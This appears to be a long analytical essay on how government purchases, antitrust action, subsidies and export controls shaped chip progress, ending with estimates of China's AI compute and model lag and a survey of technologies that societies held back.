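A transistor is a small electronic switch or amplifier, and an integrated circuit, or chip, combines many of them on one piece of material such as silicon. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947 to improve telephone equipment. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working chip in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version suited to mass production in 1959. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in the industry, reports that Kilby had no government funding.

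The armed forces were paying for other ways to shrink electronics at the time. The army spent $26 million on one programme, and the navy and air force each backed a different approach, but none produced the chip. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT report which concluded that almost no major semiconductor innovation had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. Still, Texas Instruments apparently had military customers in mind when Kilby did his work, so the prospect of sales may have encouraged the invention. Brock argues in *An Existential Entrepreneur* that the armed forces played a more active role, identifying the obstacles in electronics and working continuously to remove them.

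Government money mattered more after the chip was invented. The air force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop it and largely paid for the company's first advanced chip factory in 1961, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. The air force also supported the company in building two equivalent computers, one from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 chips, as War on the Rocks describes. Commercial chips did not depend on Apollo, since Fairchild began selling them two months before President Kennedy's 1961 Moon speech, as EEJournal points out. But private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using chips in its new 360 series of computers.

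### Missiles and spacecraft as customers

In 1962 NASA announced that Apollo's prototype guidance computer would use chips, and the air force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. These two programmes used over 95% of all chips made in 1965, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024).

Sales records give a lower figure. The average prices in the table come from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton, which is also the source of Slomovic's figures for American sales. Dividing sales by price gives the approximate number of chips. The government shares for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates.

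| Year | Sales | Government share | Average price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 million |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 | 29 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 | 69 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 | 134 million |

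In 1965 the whole federal government accounted for 72% of sales by value. That would amount to 95% of the chips only if private customers paid more than seven times as much per chip as the government did. They probably paid less than the government, because in the late 1950s the armed forces paid about twice as much as private customers for semiconductors. If the government still paid twice as much in 1965, it bought little more than half of the chips. The 95% figure fits 1963 much better.

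The Computer History Museum reports that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer for American chips by 1965, so Apollo's share was at most half of the government's 72%, or 36%. The common claim that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s, repeated in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), therefore cannot be right for 1965.

Early orders can lower later costs because chip makers learn by producing. They make many identical chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and at first most of the chips don't work. If 10% work, each working chip costs as much as making ten. Raising the share to 20% halves the cost per working chip, and engineers learn to do this by processing wafers and tracing the faults. Between 1963 and 1968, cumulative production doubled almost nine times while the average price fell by 93%, which gives a learning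 rate of about 26% per doubling.

Slomovic lists other benefits of the government's orders. High initial prices justified the companies' investment, payments during the work reduced their risk, and military engineers gave them detailed feedback. The government also wanted a second supplier for each product, so companies had to teach one another how to make it. Better designs and competition would have lowered prices somewhat anyway, so the learning rate overstates the effect of production experience alone.

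### How many years the orders replaced

By the end of 1965, companies had sold about 12.3 million chips. If private customers paid the average price, they had bought about 3 million of them. How much longer would private customers have taken to buy 12.3 million on their own?

The lowest estimate uses their actual purchases. They bought about 14 million chips in 1966, so they would have passed 12.3 million that autumn, less than a year late. But this assumes they would have bought as many chips without the price cuts that government orders helped bring about.

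Suppose instead that private purchases had tripled every year from the roughly 32,000 chips bought in 1963. The total would have reached 12.3 million early in 1969, about three years late. If purchases had only doubled each year, the total would have reached that level in mid-1971, five and a half years late. Both growth rates are illustrative, and private purchases actually grew about eightfold in 1965, when chip prices were falling rapidly.

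A gain of one to three years seems more likely than five, because computer makers already needed smaller and more reliable circuits. Slomovic describes a similar view, that government intervention brought the industry forward by a few years at best, but doubts that anyone can separate military from commercial causes. Up to the end of 1965, the government spent only about $111 million on chips. It got roughly 9 million of them, fewer than the industry sold in an average month of 1968. Those purchases could save years only because the market was so small at the time.

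### Bell's patents

The American government also influenced the industry through an antitrust case. In 1949 it sued the Bell telephone system for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against breaking Bell up, and the case ended in a settlement in January 1956. The settlement barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. It also required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge to everyone but three large companies that already had agreements with it. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

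Inventors normally have to cite the earlier patents they use, even if the licence is free, so Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used citations to measure how much later invention built on the Bell patents. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical field that had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The two groups kept receiving similar numbers of citations until 1954, which makes the comparison more convincing. Over the next several years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

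Innovation did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a rival could use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

Five years of follow-on invention at 1.17 times the normal rate adds about ten months' worth of invention. This estimate assumes that citations measure progress, which they do only roughly. The older patents in the main sample had an average of about four years left to run, so the settlement could not have made them free to use much sooner.

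For transistors, the lawsuit mattered more than the settlement. Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power while the case was open, so in 1952 they began licensing the transistor on standard terms. More than 100 people from 40 companies attended Bell's nine-day course, and 30 of those companies each paid a $25,000 advance for a licence. Citations of transistor-related patents then rose by about 52%, though Watzinger and colleagues warn that citations of such an exceptional invention might have outpaced those of its comparison group anyway.

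When the licences became free in 1956, citations of the transistor patents did not jump again. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger likewise found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that licences and teaching both helped the transistor to spread, while lower royalties had no further effect. By 1953 Bell was charging only 2% of the selling price, so the fee was probably no longer an obstacle. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

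### Helping one country's companies

By the late 1970s private customers dominated the market, and the Pentagon struggled to get advanced chips that suited its weapons. It responded with a programme for very fast military chips, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. General Electric took part in the initial studies but did not win a development contract, so it paid for a similar programme itself, which by Slomovic's account ran about a year behind the government's schedule. Intel refused to take part, yet by 1988 it was about to introduce a processor with over a million transistors. The government programme therefore seems to have sped up chip development by a year at most, and only one aircraft was using its chips by 1988.

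Between 1976 and 1980, Japan's government brought five electronics companies together in the VLSI ("very large-scale integration") project to improve chip manufacturing and catch up with American companies. For the project, Nikon took apart and improved on an American machine that prints circuit patterns on wafers. By the early 1980s Japanese companies led the world in making memory chips, with fewer defects and lower costs than their American rivals. The project probably did more to help Japan catch up than to advance the frontier, because it began with imported American equipment. But Japanese companies improved that equipment, so some of the gain was new to the world.

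The United States responded with a trade agreement in 1986 and a research consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. The agreement limited Japanese sales of memory chips. American computer makers then ran short of them, though chip makers blamed the shortage on the government's delay in reaching the agreement. The agreement also helped new producers in South Korea and Taiwan enter the market.

SEMATECH had 14 member companies and a planned budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other semiconductor companies and found that members reduced their research spending. An earlier version, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, puts the reduction at about $300 million a year. Members could have spent less without learning less. If ten companies each cancel a $10 million experiment and share the cost of one, they save $90 million and all still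 get the result. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH mostly helped its members avoid this kind of duplication, so they would have had good reason to pay for the consortium without a subsidy.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, re-examined the data and found reporting errors. Only six of the 71 companies in the original sample were SEMATECH members, and 12 did not make or design semiconductors. After Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years, the estimates still pointed to lower spending but varied greatly with the method. They consider the members' contributions better evidence that the consortium was useful, because the companies paid more into it after the subsidy ended in 1996 than before.

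American companies' share of world chip sales recovered from its low point in 1988 to over 43% in 1995, ahead of Japan's 37%, according to SEMATECH figures in *Who's Up in the Chip Wars?* (Mehuron, 1996). However, market share does not measure how fast chips are improving.

Taiwan's support may have affected both how fast chips improved and where they were made. A state research institute licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976, and the government supplied almost half of the capital for TSMC, founded in 1987. TSMC makes chips that other companies design. This allowed firms such as Nvidia to develop new chips without building factories, helped by design software that DARPA had funded. Taiwan's subsidy made this kind of chip company easier to start everywhere, and it also concentrated the most advanced manufacturing in Taiwan.

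*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of contract chip makers to estimate how much they learn from production. Its preliminary estimates suggest that they learn less than commonly believed and that much of the learning crosses borders, probably because companies transfer technology and designers work with factories in several countries. If these estimates are right, subsidizing one country's factories speeds up the technology only a little, and foreign rivals share in the gain. Learning was much faster in the 1960s, but this is consistent with the estimates because cumulative production could then double within months.

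The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion for building and expanding chip factories in the United States. TSMC started making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, two years after it started making newer 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Intel's most advanced process, 18A, has also reached production in Arizona. Both projects were planned before the act passed, as TSMC announced its plant in 2020 and Intel's plan dates from 2021. The act has helped to pay for American factories, but there is little sign so far that it has advanced the frontier.

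### Does the trend bend?

If a policy changed the pace of chip progress, the long-run trend in transistor numbers or costs should bend when the policy starts or stops.

| Policy | What the trend did |
|---|---|
| Military purchases, from 1962 | Prices kept falling as the government's share shrank, though more slowly by 1968 |
| Bell settlement, 1956 | Came before the first chip, so there was no trend to bend |
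| Japan's VLSI project, 1976–80 | No clear bend |
| Taiwan's support for TSMC, from 1987 | No clear bend |
| SEMATECH subsidy, 1988–96 | New manufacturing generations began to arrive faster in the mid-1990s |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | Progress had already slowed, and few of the new factories are running |

New generations of chip manufacturing technology arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, then about every two until after 2010. SEMATECH had made shortening this gap a goal in 1992, and American Affairs credits the planning effort SEMATECH led with keeping the industry to the two-year schedule. Twelve years at one and a half times the earlier pace would put the technology six years ahead of where the earlier pace would have taken it. However, SEMATECH's subsidy ended just as the faster schedule began, so companies paid for most of the effort, and stronger competition could also have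 sped them up. The number of transistors per chip shows the change less clearly, because designers had been making chips larger in the earlier period.

The later slowdown did not coincide with the end of any subsidy. Chip costs began to fall more slowly in the 2000s, and over the past decade the industry has progressed more slowly than Moore's law predicts. The shared planning effort collapsed after 2010 because so few companies could still afford the most advanced factories.

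Policy could have mattered even if the trend were perfectly smooth. A policy that brings every milestone forward by one year moves the whole line without changing its slope. When transistor numbers double every two years, that shift makes chips about 41% denser at any given date, which is easy to miss because chips differ from one another by far more than that. Support from one source may also have replaced support from another, as when commercial customers took over from the armed forces in the late 1960s. The trend would then look smooth even if each source had been essential in its time.

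Maintaining the same pace has also become much harder. The machines that print the finest circuit patterns now cost $250 million to $400 million each. Their light source uses laser technology that an American government laboratory developed for fusion research, and chip companies began working with that laboratory on the printing method in 1997. Without that research, progress might have slowed earlier than it did, but a chart of transistor numbers does not show whether it would have.

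## Export controls on computing, from the Soviet Union to China

Western governments were restricting exports to the Soviet bloc before anyone had built a computer chip. Export controls can slow progress in the target country, in the industry that loses sales, and at the world's frontier, but they don't necessarily slow all three. Suppose a chip maker earns a fifth of its revenue in a country it is then banned from supplying. If it can't replace those sales and spends a fixed share of revenue on research, its research budget falls by a fifth. If customers elsewhere are waiting for the same chips, it loses no revenue and they get their chips sooner. The country that imposes the controls usually leads in the technology, so the frontier may not slow.

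### CoCom and the Soviet lag

In January 1950 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists 15 members, including Japan and much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union bought what it legally could, and used illegal traders and spies to get some of the rest.

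CoCom restricted the newest computers and relaxed the limits on them after about five years on average, according to the essay *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988). A Soviet ministry with enough foreign currency could therefore legally buy Western computers that were about five years old.

The Soviet lag was often longer than that. In 1988 a National Research Council committee put it at about five to ten years in many computer technologies. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) blamed much of the lag on Soviet industry itself. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, and managers had little reason to risk anything new. Design institutes and factories worked together so poorly that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product to suit the factory's equipment.

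Many historians also blame a Soviet decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers. Soviet engineers had designed some good machines, such as the BESM-6, but these could not run one another's programs. Copying IBM gave them access to a large library of existing software, but they could not start on a new generation until IBM had finished it. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and Soviet factories began producing copies in the early 1970s, about seven years later. By then IBM had announced the next generation, System/370. A country that copies every generation at that speed stays about seven years behind, even without import restrictions.

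Without CoCom, though, Soviet ministries might have bought IBM's computers instead of copying them, or bought better equipment for making the copies. Cars are a rough comparison, because Fiat legally helped the Soviet Union build a modern car factory in the late 1960s. The factory opened in 1970 with a version of a four-year-old Fiat, and its successors made descendants of that car until 2012. Access to Western technology did not let the Soviet car industry keep up, and it might not have let the computer industry keep up either.

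CoCom probably added between zero and five years to the Soviet lag. The upper figure assumes that Soviet buyers would otherwise have got the newest Western machines immediately, and it could be too low if the controls on manufacturing equipment did lasting damage to Soviet factories. The controls probably had a negligible effect on the world's frontier, because the Soviet computer industry followed the frontier rather than advancing it.

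American companies complained about what the controls cost them. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from the CoCom period, claims that about 40% of American industrial exports needed a licence. It also argues that the United States applied much tighter limits than its allies, whose companies could then take the sales. A National Academies panel found it too early to assess the effect of then-recent changes to the controls. An economist working for the panel estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs, or just under 0.2%.

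### Encryption in the 1990s

American controls covered software too. Until the end of 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition, and exported programs could generally use keys of only 40 bits. The American standard at the time was 56 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so breaking a 56-bit key took 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as much work as breaking a 40-bit key. If computing power doubles every two years, attackers need 32 years to make up that difference. In 1995 a French student broke one 40-bit key in about eight days using spare time on some 120 computers.

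The rule weakened American products abroad but could not stop the knowledge from spreading, because the mathematics was already public. Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, printed its source code in a book, which they could legally export. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government relaxed most of the limits in January 2000. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still make many websites use the weak keys.

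Encryption software spread despite export controls because a programmer anywhere could write an equivalent program in a few months. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, since making them requires factories full of equipment that only a few companies can supply.

### Controls on China since 2018

The United States began by restricting individual Chinese companies, then extended the controls to advanced computing in the whole country in October 2022.

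| Date | American action | Access for China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Bans sales of parts to the telecoms company ZTE, but lifts the ban in July after a settlement in June | Tighter, then looser |
| October 2018 | Restricts sales of chip-making tools to the memory maker Fujian Jinhua | Tighter |
| May 2019 | Restricts sales to Huawei, and in 2020 extends this to chips made abroad with American tools | Tighter |
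| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chip-making tools for all of China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds more tools, and chips that Nvidia had weakened to fit the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Adds the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but announces in May that it will not enforce it | Tighter, then looser |
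| April 2025 | Restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for China, but agrees in July to allow sales | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Begins considering sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

The controls had to cover other countries to prevent leakage. In 2023, the American government extended the licence requirement for chip-making tools to 21 more countries under its arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the controls worldwide. It aimed to give trusted buyers access to large clusters of advanced chips while keeping the most capable AI from hostile buyers, according to the firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New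 License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

The decision not to enforce that system may have opened a gap. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying that companies with headquarters in China still needed licences wherever they operated (BIS (2026)). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that this requirement dated from November 2023, so the guidance clarified the existing law and did not change it.

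The United States attached conditions when it loosened its controls in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says that sellers of chips such as the H200 must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against misuse by remote users, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

Some chips reached Chinese companies illegally. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range too wide to help much in measuring the controls' effect. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of buying servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *White House* (Stan,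 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

Other Chinese developers rented chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill restricting this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of computing power.

### Tools, memory and finished chips

A developer that buys finished chips gets more compute within weeks. A country that buys chip-making tools must first build and tune a factory, but the factory can then produce chips for years. A ban on chips therefore affects compute sooner than a ban on tools, but for less time.

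The most important tools are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. China cannot buy the most advanced ones, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) write that China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. If a country can make processors for two million AI chips a year but has memory for only one million, it can finish only one million, and making more processors would not raise that number.

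Imported AI chips avoid both problems, since they arrive with their memory attached. Allowing sales of the H200 can therefore help Chinese developers a great deal even if the controls on tools and memory stay in place. These sales may also slow China's chip industry by taking customers from Huawei.

### How much compute China has

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye estimate that its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's current B300. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

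The formula log k / log g converts this 25-fold gap into years. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate the gap takes log 25 / log 2.5, or about three and a half years, to close. This is close to Somala and Bye's own estimate that Huawei is around four years behind and will probably remain so until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate for weaker chips by connecting up to 8,192 of them into one system, and by stacking processors vertically from 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to start stacking in 2028.

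Satellite images offer a way to check these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power its computers could draw from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs, and used this and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that its computing power was equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

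Such conversions are rough. Cottier and Bye treat a B300 as equal to about 2.5 H100s, while the comparison with Huawei's flagship implies about 3.5. But this difference is far too small to close a 25-fold gap.

China's total supply of AI compute is larger than Huawei's output suggests, because it also includes imported chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The China analyst Dan Wang gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. If total compute grows at the same rate of 2.5 times a year, these ratios put China 2.1 to 2.4 years behind. Chinese developers have had somewhat more compute than the ratios imply, because they could also rent chips abroad.

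### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI models are much less than two years behind American ones. Most published estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

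Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on a general index and looked for the date when a public closed model first matched it. The research group Epoch AI used its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in hacking skill. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with published questions from those with secret ones.

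| What the test measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability, the same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of software tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
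| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Part of the variation comes from the measurement date. Moonshot's lag grew by 29 days between the first two rows because no better open-weight model came out in that time. A new release can shorten the lag immediately.

The measured lag also depends on the type of test. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on public test questions, or on very similar ones, without improving it as much on unfamiliar problems. This may explain why the lag is longer on private benchmarks. An index of general ability can also hide a weakness in one skill, such as hacking. Raschka notes that American developers may reach a given level privately months before they release anything. Comparisons of public models would then understate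 the gap.

Researchers even disagree about when the gap was widest. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, and fell to two to three and a half months by mid-2026. But the study of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The AISI study found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months overall.

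### Copying from American models

Chinese developers have kept the lag short partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new model learns to solve problems that would otherwise take much more compute, or expensive human experts, to teach it. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3, and that it switched between methods of access to avoid detection.

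Like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM, a developer that relies on distillation must wait for its rival to release something to copy. But the lag is now a few months instead of seven years, because a model's answers are available on the day it is released and the developer doesn't have to build a factory to use them.

American companies have begun to prevent this. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters instead, which it says matches models three or four times that size. The controls seem to have delayed one model while encouraging work on using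 compute more efficiently.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, anonymous people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. The rule, however, requires licences rather than banning all access. Slower releases would probably increase the average lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out. If the lag grows by a day each day until the next release six months later, it averages about five months. With a year between releases, it would average about eight months, even if each new model still started 64 days behind.

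If each release also brought no more improvement than before, Moonshot would progress at half its earlier speed. By the formula (1 − r)T, it would then fall another six months behind for each year of the restriction. The Chinese industry as a whole would fall behind more slowly if other developers depended less on overseas chips. But they face similar pressure. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and AI companies acting at the same time against methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

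### American losses and Chinese substitutes

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what the market would have predicted, a combined loss of around $130 billion. Their revenue, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The study found little sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

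The result may be different for AI chips because demand has been so strong. China was still valuable to Nvidia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated officials in Washington and Beijing for years to keep selling there, until his abrupt resignation on 12 November 2026. But the world's supply of AI compute kept growing quickly throughout the controls, so any lost Chinese revenue has not visibly held back production.

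The New York economists also cite evidence that the controls led China to promote domestic innovation and buy more from non-American suppliers. Huawei's sales fit this pattern. Cottier and Bye use estimates that it had sold about 1.5 million of its two main older AI chips, the 910B and 910C, by the end of March 2026. Many of its customers would probably have bought Nvidia chips instead if they had been freely available. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects Chinese developers to depend on Huawei even more now that the United States has acted against smuggling, renting and distillation together.

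The controls have thus sped up China's replacement of American chips while limiting the quality of the replacements. Huawei gained customers it might never have had, but it still cannot get the equipment it needs to catch up with Nvidia. If China develops its own advanced lithography machines in the 2030s, much of its motive will have come from the controls, and American toolmakers could permanently lose the Chinese market.

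There is no sign that the controls have slowed the world's frontier. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen faster since late 2024 than before. The November 2026 rule may even have helped American developers slightly. By late that month, data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence, but we would expect such a fall if chips were moving from Chinese users to others. Worldwide limits on compute, which some have proposed, would work differently because they would also restrict the leading developers.

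In the longer run, export controls could slow progress at the frontier if Chinese researchers have less compute and publish fewer useful methods. The controls could also speed it up by leading more Chinese researchers to join American laboratories, since Wang notes that access to compute is one reason they come.

### The lag without controls

China might still lag without the controls, because American AI companies earn much more revenue and would probably have bought more chips anyway. If China had a third as much compute as the United States, instead of a seventh, and compute grew 2.5 times a year, China would be about 14 months behind in compute instead of about 25. If the lag in models shrank in the same proportion, a lag of six months today would have been a little over three months. On these assumptions, the controls account for two or three months of the lag in models.

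The true figure could easily be much smaller or larger. For several years Chinese developers could use chips they had already bought, import slightly weaker ones or rent the best ones abroad, so the controls may have had little effect on their models until recently. By most of the measures above, the lag narrowed between 2024 and mid-2026, although the rules on chips had mostly become stricter by the end of 2024. But distillation may have hidden the effect of scarce compute by letting Chinese developers reach high scores without the research they would need to lead. With unrestricted chips some of them might be ahead by now, in which case the controls would have set them back by more than the whole observed lag.

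The effect is plausibly between zero and about nine months, and most likely a few months. Past evidence cannot narrow this range much, because no similar country was free of the controls. The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, since it affects developers that rent chips abroad much more than those that use Huawei chips at home. If the first group falls further behind the second during 2027, the difference would be a more direct estimate of the delay caused by the rule. The comparison would have to allow for the new defences against distillation, which arrived at almost the same time and may have affected some developers more than others.

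## Surveys of many technologies, and which of them AI resembles

The cases so far, including nuclear power and supersonic flight, are famous and may not be typical. Several researchers have instead surveyed many technologies at once, partly to judge how far policy could slow AI. The choice of cases limits what a survey can show. A list of twenty technologies that people held back proves that holding back is possible. To estimate how often it happens, a researcher must also count the technologies that people had similar reasons to hold back but that went ahead anyway.

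### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, then study the promising ones. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws lessons from the first three case studies, which Jeffrey Heninger completed.

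One case is geoengineering, specifically cooling the planet by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research, including small experiments. They object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although experiments are the main way to find out. The taboo on research weakened after 2006, when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

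Some countries gave up benefits from nuclear power worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in American nuclear construction costs to safety oversight, but the cost records support a much smaller effect.

The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, which is the only estimate of lost time among the three cases. But ethics committees rarely allow them, and researchers ran the first one for a covid-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

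Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when the law supports them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined and would lose its standing among doctors. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful. Limits on the use of a technology can also slow its development, because companies learn less when they build less of it.

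AI Impacts chose all three technologies because people had resisted them, so the features they share might be just as common among technologies that went ahead. To estimate how often such resistance happens, someone would have to count every valuable technology that raised serious worries about safety or ethics, which nobody has done. These three would be half of the total if there have been six, but only 5% if there have been sixty.

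Korzekwa is most unsure about who would have gained. Earlier vaccines would have benefited almost everyone, but Pfizer and Moderna could not have charged for most of that benefit, so the temptation in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can sell what they develop, which probably gives them a stronger reason to continue.

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a longer and more varied list. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton nuclear bomb, about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, but nobody built it.

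Some entries do not involve restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up a loom, for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, also on the list, fell short mainly because the technology was not ready. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish, but argues that such lists probably undercount restraint because people forget technologies that nobody built. That is plausible, although many forgotten proposals would never have worked. A fair estimate of how often restraint occurs would be based only on proposals that were feasible and useful to someone.

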